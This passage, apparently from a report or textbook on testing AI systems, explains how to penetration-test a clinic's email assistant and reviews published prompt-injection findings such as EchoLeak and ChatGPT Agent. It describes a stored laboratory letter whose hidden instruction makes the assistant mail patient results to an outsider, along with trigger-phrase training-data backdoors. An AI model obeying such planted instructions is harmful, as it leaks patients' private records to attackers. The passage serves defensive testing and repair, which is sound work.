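Scarfone and colleagues advise testers to reproduce both the most likely attacks and the most damaging ones, including those by a malicious administrator. The clinic's misuse cases already list such attacks. Tjoa, Buttinger and colleagues, in an early proposal for penetration tests of AI systems, add that testers should consider the attacker's business case. A blackmailer has good reason to steal medical records but little to make the assistant write offensive text. OWASP suggests setting aside attacks whose consequences the owner would accept, but not discarding them, in case the owner changes its mind.

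The tester has to decide how much inside information to accept. In a traditional outsider test, as Scarfone and colleagues describe it, the tester gets almost no information about the target, so part of the budget goes on finding out what a patient attacker could discover for free. The clinic gives its tester grey-box access to the traces, which show why an attempt failed. But the attempts themselves may use only an email account, because that is all an outsider has.

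The clinic and the tester then write down the plan:

| Part of the plan | Decision |
|---|---|
| Attacker's starting point | An email account, the clinic's address and one patient's name |
| Goal | Get information from a patient's record to someone who shouldn't have it |
| Success | The recorder captures a message that discloses such information to an address not on that patient's file |
| Partial result | The assistant retrieves the wrong file but doesn't send it |
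| Ordinary runs | 50 harmless enquiries, before any attack |
| Fixed batch | 150 hostile emails, each worded differently and sent once |
| Repeats | 50 further runs of any email that succeeds |
| Open phase | Three days in which the tester may try any method within the scope |
| Held fixed | Model version, randomness settings, standing instructions, tools, permissions, mail filter and document store |

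Testers do the ordinary runs first because every attack would fail on a broken copy of the system. A related reason, from OWASP, is that a tester who hasn't seen a safeguard work under normal conditions can't tell whether an attack defeated it or it never worked.

To keep the conditions fixed, the tester has to restore the document store and any saved memory after each attempt. Otherwise a file left behind by attempt 12 could help attempt 13, and the tester would wrongly count the two results as independent. The test system should have the same version and settings as the live one, and the hostile emails should pass through the same mail filter, because an attack that works on the bare model may fail against the clinic's whole system, or the other way round.

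The plan also has to define what counts as one attempt. If the tester sends ten emails in one conversation and only the last one produces a leak, the success rate is 10% per email but 100% per conversation. In the fixed batch, each email is a separate conversation. The tester saves longer exchanges for the open phase. OWASP warns that resisting a single message doesn't predict how a system will behave over a long conversation, because an attacker can change the request gradually.

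### Why one attempt proves little

Language models usually pick each piece of text partly at random, so the same email can fail in one run and succeed in the next. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

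1 − (1 − p)^k.

A low rate per attempt can still produce a high rate per attacker:

| Success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 2% | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% |

A tester who tried one email against a system with a 2% leak rate would almost certainly see nothing wrong. A blackmailer could send a hundred emails in an afternoon for free and would probably succeed. The table also shows that if the clinic noticed the attack early and blocked the attacker after ten emails, the chance of a leak would fall from 87% to 18%, unless the attacker continued from a new address.

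The clinic's 150 emails produce no leaks. The success rate could still be above zero, so the useful question is how high it could be without making this result surprising. The usual convention is to look for the rate at which n failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

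p ≈ 3 / n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 150 clean attempts, the 95% upper bound is about 2% (1.98% without the approximation). The same rule gave the 1% bound for the sample of 300 emails from the clinic's log.

Even if the success rate is "at most 2%", an attacker who tries repeatedly may be likely to succeed. At the upper bound, 150 attempts all fail with probability 0.05, so 100 attempts all fail with probability 0.05^(100/150), or 0.136. The chance of at least one success in 100 further attempts could therefore be as high as 86%. The true rate may be zero, but 150 failed attempts are too few to rule out a chance that high. To lower the upper bound for 100 further attempts to 5%, the tester would need about 5,800 attempts without a success, which is practical only with automation.

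### Repeated wordings and attackers who adapt

The tester sent 150 different emails because repeating a few would have given a much weaker result. Suppose the tester had instead sent 10 different emails 15 times each. If each wording either always works or never works, the repeats add nothing, and the tester has made only 10 attempts. The upper bound on the share of wordings that work is then 26% instead of 2%. Repeats are useful after a success, to measure how reliably that email works.

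NVISO mentions that testers can make runs easier to reproduce by fixing the random seed and setting the temperature, which controls how much the model's output varies, to zero. This helps engineers compare two versions of a system. But if the live assistant runs at a higher temperature, these runs don't show how often it would leak.

A larger problem is that the rule of three applies only to future attempts that resemble the ones in the test. It works well for accidental failures, where patients keep sending the same mix of emails. But an attacker can read the assistant's replies, drop what fails and build on what nearly works, so his tenth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than his first.

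The attacker can also practise elsewhere. Tjoa and colleagues argue that testers must assume an attacker may have his own running copy of the algorithm, on which he can try as many inputs as he likes. This is quite realistic for the clinic, because anyone can rent the same model. The first hostile email to reach the clinic might be the best of several thousand that the attacker tried beforehand. Even if every other email the testers try fails, those results put no bound on that email's success rate.

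NVISO describes a chatbot whose developers had tested it against known jailbreaks. Two days after launch, a user got it to reveal its instructions with a variation that wasn't in the test set. NVISO sells security services and doesn't identify the developers, so the story is little more than an illustration. Still, this kind of failure is to be expected when testers use a fixed list of attacks, because attackers aren't limited to that list.

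This is why the clinic's plan has an open phase. In this phase the tester may adapt to every result, which gives a better chance of finding a weakness but makes the attempts neither independent nor alike. If the tester gets the system to leak a file on the fortieth try, "1 in 40" is not an attack success rate that applies elsewhere. The tester should report the time, skill and access the attack required, then repeat the successful version under fixed conditions to measure how often it works. If the open phase finds nothing, the tester should report only that one tester with access to the traces didn't succeed in three days.

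The clinic should take an attack seriously even if it needs hundreds of variations to succeed. OWASP thinks that resistance to variations mainly stops people who are just playing around, since tools for generating them are widely available. It expects a system to withstand deliberate effort where the harm is severe, and medical records clearly fall in that category.

### Errors by the judge

A person or a program has to decide whether the attack succeeded in each run. OWASP recommends pairing every attack with its own way of detecting success, so that the test can run automatically. It finds that checking the resulting action usually works better than checking the model's text. The clinic's recorder can compare each recipient with the addresses on file. The tester can also put a unique made-up reference number in each invented record and search outgoing messages for it.

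Neither check is complete. A reply to an outsider might disclose nothing, for example if it says only that the office is closed on Friday. Another might mention that a patient is due back at the cancer clinic without quoting her file. A person can judge such messages well but slowly, so testers often use a language model as the judge.

The judge can miss a real success or report one that didn't happen. To measure both errors, people first label a set of messages, as with the log scanner. If real leaks are rare, a random sample will contain too few of them, so the tester writes some. Suppose the set contains 100 messages that disclose patient information and 400 that don't. The judge flags 90 of the 100 and 8 of the 400, so its detection rate s is 90% and its false alarm rate f is 2%.

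If the true success rate is p, the share of runs that the judge flags will on average be

q = s × p + f × (1 − p),

which gives

p = (q − f) / (s − f).

If the judge flags 5% of runs, the corrected success rate is (0.05 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or about 3.4%. If there were no leaks, the judge would flag about 3 of 150 runs. If the true rate were 1%, more than two-thirds of its flags would be false alarms.

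Missed leaks matter more than false alarms here, as they did in the log search. If the judge catches a share s of leaks, the rule of three gives a bound of 3 / (s × n) after n clean attempts. With s at about 90%, the clinic's bound after 150 clean attempts rises from 2% to 2.2%. If the judge caught only half of the leaks, the bound would be 4%.

These corrections are only as good as the labelled set. The tester's invented leaks may be more obvious than real ones, and a judge that does well in English may do badly in another language. A model that reads the whole trace also reads the attacker's text, which may influence its verdict. Adding a second judge is of limited help because two language models may well make the same mistakes. Scarfone and colleagues warn that two automated scanners can produce the same false findings, and they consider manual examination slower but usually more accurate.

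### Linking weaknesses into a path to harm

Most penetration testers look for combinations of weaknesses that give more access than any one of them. In the open phase, the clinic's tester notices from the traces that the filter checks the text of incoming emails but not attached laboratory reports. The mail software saves these reports in the document store, where the assistant may find them later. This suggests a path with four steps:

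1. An outsider pretends to be a laboratory, and the software stores a letter that contains a hidden instruction.
2. Days later, a patient asks about a result, and the search retrieves the letter along with her documents.
3. The assistant follows the instruction.
4. The sending tool accepts the outsider's address, and the patient's results leave the clinic.

Each step might look harmless in a separate review, so the tester has to show that they work together.

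OWASP advises testers to submit a document containing planted instructions through the real intake process, instead of pasting it into the model's input. It also advises them to check whether the search finds the document before checking whether the model follows the instructions. Otherwise, a failed attack could mean either that the model resisted the instructions or that it never received them. Testers also shouldn't guarantee that the document ranks first in the search results, since an outsider couldn't do that.

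The tester stores a letter and sends 150 ordinary patient enquiries, restoring the copy after each. The search retrieves the letter in 60 runs (40%), and the assistant leaks results in 6 of those (10%). The whole path therefore succeeds in 4% of runs (between about 1.5% and 8.5% at 95% confidence).

The 4% figure understates the risk, because a stored letter can cause a leak with every enquiry, while an attacker who sends hostile emails needs a new one for each attempt. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one leak after 50 enquiries is 1 − 0.96^50, or 87%, and the clinic receives more than 50 enquiries a day. The clean result from the 150 emails was correct, but it applied to a different route.

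### Rating severity and reporting

The tester phones the manager the same day because the letter could already expose patients on the live system. Scarfone and colleagues recommend reporting critical weaknesses as soon as the tester finds them, without waiting for the final report.

For AI agents, OWASP suggests rating a finding by how much the agent can do without a person, whether the attack persists between sessions, whether it can spread to other agents, and whether the harm is reversible. The stored letter rates badly on three of these because the assistant acts alone, the letter stays in the store, and nobody can recall a sent email. The attack can't spread to other agents because the clinic has only one.

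OWASP lets an organisation accept some risk if an alert would bring a response in time. An alert that arrives after the message is sent would not protect the first patient, though it could reduce the number of patients affected later. OWASP also cautions against dismissing a serious outcome because it appeared only a few times, and advises testers to assume that attackers already know the methods used in the test.

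The main table in the clinic's report might look like this:

| Finding | Result | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| A stored letter can make the assistant send a patient's results to an outsider | 6 of 150 runs | Critical |
| The sending tool accepts any address | 1 direct call, accepted | High |
| The software stores letters from anyone who claims to be a laboratory | 5 of 5 letters stored | High |
| An instruction in the text of an email can cause a leak | 0 of 150 emails; upper bound about 2% for similar emails | Not demonstrated |
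| Someone tampered with the model's training | The clinic has no access | Not tested |

The report should also give the model version, the settings, the dates and the judge's measured errors, so that another tester can repeat the work. Scarfone and colleagues recommend logging every action with its time and the tool used. With this log, the clinic can tell the tester's activity from a real attack. The log also helps protect the tester from blame if something unrelated breaks that week.

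They also recommend tracing each weakness to its root cause, which often lies in how the organisation works. Here, the clinic added a filter for the attack it had just suffered without revisiting its list of misuse cases. Because the report shows an attacker where to begin, the clinic should encrypt it, limit who can read it, and agree with the tester when to destroy the remaining copies.

### Repairing and retesting

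The clinic makes the sending tool enforce the address rule from its use-case analysis, so a patient's documents can go only to an address on that patient's file. The clinic also accepts laboratory letters only from senders it has verified. It makes both changes on the copy first, because a repair can break something else. The tester repeats the 50 harmless enquiries to check that patients still get answers.

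Scarfone and colleagues say that the tester has to reproduce the original test exactly to confirm a repair. For an AI system, this includes running the test enough times to tell whether the repair worked. Before the repair, the letter caused a leak in 4% of runs. If the repair had done nothing, there would still be a 44% chance (0.96^20) that 20 new runs would all be clean, so a retest that short would prove very little. With 150 runs, the chance is about 0.2%.

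Even if every attack fails in the retest, one of the clinic's repairs may not work. If the new check on senders keeps the letter out of the store, the 150 runs never reach the sending tool, so they don't test the address rule. The tester should therefore test each repair separately. To test the address rule, the tester puts the letter in the store by hand and also repeats the direct call to the tool.

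Repairs also change what an attacker would try next. Once results can go only to addresses on file, the obvious target is the procedure for changing an address. An outsider might phone the reception desk and pretend to be a patient who has moved. This is social engineering, which means tricking people instead of machines. The clinic's original scope didn't include it, so the clinic would need to extend the authorisation before the tester could try it.

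Scarfone and colleagues think that a penetration test once a year may be enough, given the cost and risk, with cheaper scans in between. OWASP recommends running the prompt injection tests regularly, and at least before deployment. A yearly test is not enough for the parts that depend on a rented model, because the provider can replace the model at any time. The clinic can automate the fixed batch and the stored letter, and run them whenever the model's version changes. It can run the more expensive open phase once a year, or when it gives the assistant a new tool.

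## What penetration tests have found and what they miss

The stored-letter attack on the clinic combined a flaw in ordinary software with a weakness in the model. Published tests of commercial AI products have also found ordinary software flaws, flaws in how a product connects its model to data, and attacks that combine both kinds of flaw.

### An outdated video component

By October 2024, Microsoft's AI red team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes one product that processed videos with generative AI and relied on an old version of FFmpeg, a common program for handling video files. An attacker could have uploaded a specially made file to make the service contact internal systems that outsiders can't reach, and might have gained further privileges there.

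The product's developers updated FFmpeg and moved it into an isolated environment with no network access. The update removed the known flaw, and the isolation limits what an attacker could do with another one. The clinic's software for opening attached laboratory reports has a similar component, which a tester who looked only at the model would miss.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite a flaw in how GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot sent their answers over the internet. The answers were encrypted but sent in pieces, and an eavesdropper could reconstruct the text from the lengths of the pieces. Only a more secure method of transmission could fix this, not better training of the model.

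In their experience, simple attacks written by hand often work as well as mathematical ones that require access to the model's internals. The clinic's tester therefore loses less than one might expect by not having access to the weights.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails and documents. In January 2025, security researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft that a single email from an outsider could make Copilot leak confidential data. The attacker needed no account, and the victim didn't have to click on anything. Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* that the attack got past several defences in a row, including Microsoft's classifier for detecting injected instructions, which is the same type of defence as the clinic's mail filter.

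Microsoft finished fixing the flaw in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Customers had nothing to install because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers. The flaw has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

### Combined flaws in ChatGPT Agent

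ChatGPT Agent carries out tasks for a user by operating a computer, including on websites where the user has logged in. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, had early access to the product and attacked the released version in July 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two conventional security flaws. CAISI at first thought other protections made them impossible to exploit.

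On further analysis, CAISI got past those protections by combining the two flaws with a prompt injection. The attack worked about half the time. A skilled attacker could have taken remote control of the computer the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

The CAISI team had specialists in both conventional security and AI. A conventional tester might have dismissed the two flaws as harmless, and a tester who examined only the model might have found an injection but no way to exploit it. The team also used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws.

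The 50% figure is less precise than it looks, because OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts CAISI made. If the attack succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from 19% to 81% (at 95% confidence).

### Live products and known exploitation

EchoLeak and the ChatGPT Agent flaws affected products that people were already using. Microsoft doesn't say whether customers were using the video product when its red team attacked it. The measurements below come mostly from simulated environments, where an agent's tools and data are imitations.

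| Finding | Found by | Time to repair | Exploitation outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated video component | Microsoft's own red team | Not published | None reported |
| EchoLeak | Aim Labs, an outside team | About four months | None, according to Microsoft |
| ChatGPT Agent flaws | CAISI, by agreement with OpenAI | One business day | None reported |

Outsiders can't easily check the last column, because Microsoft and OpenAI run these products on their own servers and hold the logs. A statement that nobody exploited a flaw is therefore only as reliable as the company's search for signs of exploitation.

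### Controlled measurements from 2025

In January 2025, CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reported tests of an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces, and gave the agent an ordinary task whose data contained hidden instructions. The strongest published attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK's AISI then used some of the tasks to develop new attacks for this model and tested the attacks on other tasks, where the strongest succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in three simulated environments that they were not designed for.

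The model resisted the old attacks much better than its predecessor did, but that showed little about how it would handle attacks designed for it. A buyer who had seen only the 11% figure would have thought the model fairly safe.

CAISI also found that repeating attacks raised their average success rate from 57% on one attempt to 80% within 25 attempts, across five malicious tasks such as sending a security code to a stranger. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost certainly succeed. The 80% rate suggests that some attacks hardly ever work in a given situation, so an attacker gains more by changing the attack than by repeating it. Success rates also varied widely between tasks. The agent often ran a malicious program but seldom completed a long theft of files, although both would do serious harm.

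In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran a much larger test, a public competition with $171,800 in prizes, sponsored by the UK's AISI and several AI developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, including at least one against each model. In one example, an attacker got an AI medical assistant to disclose another patient's records.

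Indirect injection, the clinic's main danger, had an average success rate of 27.1%, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks through the chat. The overall average was 12.7%, although the 62,000 successes are only 3.4% of the 1.8 million attempts. The figures probably differ because the paper divides by user sessions, which can contain several attempts.

Gray Swan ran a follow-up competition in late 2025 on indirect injection alone. Participants now had to make the agent do something harmful without the user noticing it in the agent's final answer. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,648 successes in about 272,000 attempts by 464 people. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even for Opus 4.5, participants found a working attack in 13 of 37 scenarios.

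Dziemian and colleagues regard these rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. I doubt the bound holds for a skilled attacker, because the rates average over all participants, including beginners, and a small number of skilled people produced a large share of the successes.

### Results on models from 2026

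Many of the models in those tests are now out of date. Most of the available figures for newer models come from their developers. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and VentureBeat report Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* and TechFeed give the figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives those for GPT-5.6 Sol.

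| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan's "very strong" attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Operating a graphical interface, without extra safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Restricted coding environment | 0% | 0% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's newer benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 |
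| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Gray Swan's newer benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) | OpenAI's tests of indirect injection | 3.77% on average | – |

Only the rows for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 are directly comparable, since both models faced the same benchmark of 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. The drop in the attack success rate from 5.5% to 2.0% is progress on that benchmark. Comparing the other rows can mislead. For example, the success rate against Opus 4.5 was 0.5% in the public competition and 4.7% here because the attacks were different.

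An attack's chance of success depends on the setting as well as the model. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in the coding environment, but with a graphical interface, an attacker with 200 attempts got through 78.6% of the time. Anthropic's extra safeguards reduced that to 57.1%. For Opus 4.8, they cut the success rate of single attempts in coding from 7.03% to 2.09%, VentureBeat reports. Opus 4.8 may have faced a stronger attacker, so its higher rate in coding doesn't show that it is weaker than Opus 4.6.

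Anthropic also reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. That is an excellent result, but it doesn't show that prompt injection is solved, because by the rule of three it is compatible with a weakness in up to 2.3% of similar scenarios. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had a failure rate of only about 0.05% against direct attacks. Indirect injection therefore still looks like the harder problem, although the two tests used different attacks.

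Open-weight models vary more. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 11 of them, including the company's own model, Beam, on one fixed attack that poses as the user. The success rate ranged from 0% to 45%, and Beam's was about 3%. Reflection AI warns that 0% means only that no attack succeeded in these runs. The rate can also be low because an agent does very little. One of the models completed few tasks even when nobody attacked it.

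Reflection AI also hired Gray Swan to attack Beam with an automated attacker that adapts and makes up to 200 attempts per scenario. Single attempts at indirect injection rarely succeeded, but in most scenarios at least one did. For a clinic choosing a model, this result is more informative than the 3%, because a blackmailer needs only one attempt to succeed. Gray Swan had trained the attacker against Claude models, so the result isn't a fair basis for ranking Beam against other models.

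### What a short test leaves out

In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, the number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in a straight line as participants made more attempts. The line would have flattened if they had been running out of attacks to find. A test that ends after three days, like the clinic's open phase, therefore ends because the budget has run out, and more time would probably have produced more findings. Stopping early can also lead a team to underrate the flaws it has found. CAISI at first judged the two ChatGPT Agent flaws to be of no use to an attacker, and a team that had stopped at that point would have reported them that way.

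Testers find more when they have more time and access. In 2025, the UK's AISI spent several months attacking the safeguards that keep OpenAI's models from helping with biological weapons, and filed more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI gave it prototypes of the safeguards, model versions without certain protections, and the reasoning text of the monitoring models. This was red teaming rather than a penetration test, but several findings were configuration errors a penetration tester would also look for, which let harmful content through unnoticed.

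The agreed scope of a test can exclude an important attack. In both competitions, the organisers imitated the software around the model, and in the follow-up participants could change only one marked piece of text. Nobody could have found the ChatGPT Agent attack in such a test. Bullwinkel and colleagues also warn that testers who ignore the ordinary software around a model will probably miss important flaws.

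Results go out of date when the model changes. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from their competition on a range of models. The attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model was safer in this case, but the clinic can't assume that the next update will be. A change of settings can also matter. The attacks worked on Kimi K2 30% of the time with its reasoning mode on and 35% with it off.

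The attacks also go out of date. When researchers built a benchmark from the spring 2025 competition, most models broke the rules in nearly every scenario within ten attempts. *Prompt Injection Robustness* reports that about a year later, Claude Mythos Preview failed on 0.1% of single attempts, and its failure rate stayed near zero over 100 attempts. Anthropic has since stopped using that benchmark because its models had almost reached the best possible score.

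Attackers can reuse attacks that beat a resistant model against other models. The 44 attacks in the set that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44–81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of those that had beaten the much weaker Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus 4.5. A tester who collects attacks from a weak model will therefore learn little about a resistant one. The clinic's tester should try attacks that have beaten the most resistant models, because a serious attacker would try them too.

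### Poisoned training data

A penetration tester has little chance of finding a flaw that someone planted in the training data. Suppose an attacker trained the clinic's model to release records whenever an email contains a particular three-word phrase. With 10,000 common words there are a trillion such phrases, and a tester who tried a thousand a second would need about 32 years to try them all. The clinic's 150 clean emails therefore don't show whether the model has such a flaw.

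The clinic's address rule is a better defence than testing because it works regardless of what makes the model misbehave. A tester can verify the rule without knowing what might trigger the misbehaviour.

### Repairs that stop only one attack

*Breaking down 'EchoLeak'* (Willison, 2025) calls EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks that researchers had already demonstrated in a dozen products. All of them depend on the combination that the clinic's use-case analysis identified: private data, text from strangers and a way to send data out. Microsoft closed the route that Aim Labs had found. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Fixes Flaw That Left Gmail Data Vulnerable* reports that three months later OpenAI fixed a flaw in its Deep Research agent that had exposed users' email data. The security company Radware had found the flaw.

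Bullwinkel and colleagues expect this to continue. They write that filters and better training can reduce the risk but not eliminate it, and that developers should assume a model that receives untrusted text can produce any output, including any private data it has been given. They think the realistic aim is to make attacks not worth carrying out, by repeatedly attacking the system and fixing the weaknesses found.

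Such repairs can look better than they are if the developer retests only the original attack. Reflection AI added a short instruction telling models to treat the results of tools as data and to ignore any commands in them. For Inkling 1T, the most vulnerable model in its comparison, the attack's success rate on one set of tasks fell from 43.4% to 1.1%. The instruction is easy to add and clearly worth having. But both tests used the same attack, and Reflection AI says the results don't measure resistance to attackers who adapt. An attacker who knew about the instruction would write an email to get around it.

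The repair of Microsoft's video product is a better model because the isolation also protects against undiscovered flaws in FFmpeg. The clinic's equivalents are the address rule and a search limited to the patient who wrote. A test report should state whether each repair blocks one attack or removes the access that made the attack harmful.

A company can also use testing mainly for show. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) surveyed how the AI industry used red teaming and found no agreement on what the term covered. They consider red teaming valuable, but argue that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". The clinic could make this mistake by telling patients that its assistant has "passed a penetration test" without saying what the tester tried.

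### Statistics from testing companies

Companies that sell penetration tests also publish figures on how many of their clients had serious flaws, but clients who choose to pay for a test may differ from everyone else. Suppose 20% of all AI systems have a serious flaw, and owners of flawed systems are three times as likely to hire a tester, perhaps because something has already gone wrong. Then 43% of the tested systems would have a serious flaw. The figures could also be too low, if mainly careful companies order tests.

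Microsoft's report is less prone to this problem because it presents lessons and cases instead of a failure rate. Its charts show what the team looked for each year, not how often it found something.

Commercial interest affects individual findings too. The security company Aurascape announced that it had reported a flaw in ChatGPT's agent mode on 4 August 2025 and that OpenAI had fixed it within two weeks. In the same press release, Aurascape said its own customers were already safe. The dates are probably right, since OpenAI could easily contradict them, but the claim about customers is advertising. Gray Swan has a subtler conflict of interest, because it runs the competitions, builds the benchmarks and sells tests to the developers whose models it ranks. The involvement of CAISI and the UK's AISI partly guards against this. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming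 Competition* confirms the main result of the follow-up competition, that participants broke every model and the models differed sharply.

### Public identifiers and disclosure

When researchers find a flaw in ordinary software, it usually receives a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, so that everyone can refer to the same flaw and check whether they have repaired it. Flaws in AI products can receive these numbers too, as EchoLeak did (CVE-2025-32711). According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft assigned the number itself and marked the product as an exclusively hosted service. Customers had nothing to repair, but they can still learn from the record that their data was at risk. OpenAI's announcement of the ChatGPT Agent flaws lists no CVE numbers.

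The CVE list suits flaws in a product better than weaknesses in a model, because each record names a product and the affected versions. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, one attack template worked, with small changes, in 21 of 41 scenarios and on 9 models from different companies. It isn't obvious whose flaw that is, or when it would count as repaired, since a developer might reduce the attack's success rate from 5% to 1% without reaching zero.

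In January 2026, CAISI asked the public for advice on the security of AI agents, including how to assess their vulnerabilities (Federal Register (2026)). The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises the replies. Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network both asked for a database of AI vulnerabilities modelled on CVE. Anthropic and Microsoft argued that existing US definitions of a security incident don't fit an agent that causes harm using access it was allowed to have.

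Researchers normally report a vulnerability to the developer first and publish after it is fixed. For EchoLeak, about five months passed between report and publication. Dziemian and colleagues had to adapt this practice because they held thousands of working attacks on 13 models. They gave each developer the attacks on its own models and gave the full set to CAISI and the UK's AISI. They published only 95 attacks, all against a Qwen model, after checking that none worked on the closed models in the study.

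### Terms of service and legal protection

CAISI and the UK's AISI attacked OpenAI's systems under an agreement with the company. An independent researcher who did the same without an agreement would risk losing their account. The large AI companies' terms of service generally forbid users to bypass safeguards unless the company has approved the test, and the companies use automated monitoring to enforce this. OpenAI switched off its account-banning system for the UK AISI's tests, and says that its monitoring would probably have caught an ordinary user trying the same attacks.

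Developers have good reasons for these rules. A tester's messages look just like an attacker's, and the GTG-1002 group had posed as defensive testers. If developers lifted bans for anyone who claimed good intentions, attackers would claim them too. An experiment on a live service might also expose other customers' data, and a published attack can harm users before the developer fixes the flaw.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues reply that the rules deter honest researchers, who fear suspension or a lawsuit. Companies invite some outsiders to test their products, but they can avoid choosing the most critical ones. Longpre and colleagues ask developers to promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows the usual rules of disclosure, and not to suspend the researchers' accounts. To keep attackers from abusing the promise, developers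 could let universities or other independent bodies decide who qualifies. This vetting answers the objection about false claims fairly well, but it helps researchers without an institution less.

The law gives independent testers only partial protection. In 2022, the US Department of Justice instructed federal prosecutors not to charge people under the main federal computer crime law for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't prevent a company from suing, and it doesn't bind state prosecutors or other countries. It also covers only research into security flaws, so it might not protect someone who tests whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice.

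Getting permission through a public programme is safer. Gray Swan's competitions give participants written rules and access to the models. In November 2026, Reflection AI was co-sponsoring a three-week competition on indirect injection against agent software in use. Participants still have to keep to the targets and methods the organisers allow.

The clinic and its model provider have given the tester written permission only to attack the copy. If the tester finds that the rented model follows instructions written in a certain style, the provider's other customers may all be at risk, but the tester's contract with the clinic may forbid disclosing the flaw. The clinic, the tester and the provider should therefore agree before the test who will report such a flaw to the provider and how long the tester must wait before publishing it.

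## Where the three methods agree and where they differ

The clinic now has reports on the same assistant from the use-case analysis, the leak investigation and the penetration test. The analysts, investigators and tester worked from different evidence, but all found that the sending tool accepts any address. The analysts noticed this by comparing the tool's permissions with its purpose, the investigators found it in Tuesday's settings, and the tester proved it with a single direct call. The three reports overlap very little on most other points.

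### What each method can establish

| Question | Use-case analysis | Forensic investigation | Penetration test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the harm conceivable? | Yes, even before anyone builds the system | Yes, for harm that has occurred | Yes, for attacks the tester thinks of |
| Has it occurred? | No | Yes, if the evidence survives | Not normally |
| Can someone produce it? | Only by argument | Yes, on the system as it was that day | Yes, on the system as tested |
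| How often does it occur? | No | A minimum count, from the logs searched | A success rate per attempt, but not the number of attempts |
| Why does it occur? | A list of possible causes | The cause of one event, often only in part | Which conditions are enough to cause it |

The row on frequency is the easiest to misread. The tester planted a letter and found that it caused a leak in 4% of patient enquiries, but this rate applies only while such a letter is stored. Without one, this route causes no leaks. If someone does plant a letter and the clinic handles 50 enquiries a day, it can expect about two leaks a day until staff notice. The clinic's logs and document store can show whether outsiders have sent such letters, provided that investigators know what to look for. The clinic therefore needs both penetration testing and forensic investigation to estimate the number of leaks in a year.

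Testers can also isolate causes more easily than investigators, who have the real event but can't go back and change one detail of it. A tester can remove an instruction, keep everything else fixed and repeat the run 150 times. The replays in the clinic's investigation were an experiment of this kind. But such experiments show what can cause a leak, which may not be what caused the leak under investigation.

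An incident proves that a harm was possible, so investigators don't need to run an experiment or wonder whether a copy matched the live system. But the harm may no longer be possible if the owner has since changed the system or switched it off, as OpenAI did with its main model after the Hugging Face intrusion.

Only use-case analysis can support a claim that a harm *can't* happen. Clean logs show at most that it hasn't happened yet, and clean tests only put an upper bound on the success rate of similar attacks. For example, if software blocks every message to an address that isn't on the patient's file, no stranger can receive a file by email, whatever the model writes. This holds only if the software enforces the rule and the addresses on file are correct. The tester can check the enforcement by calling the tool directly, but an address on file will be wrong if someone tricks the receptionist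 into changing it.

### The clinic's leak in the three reports

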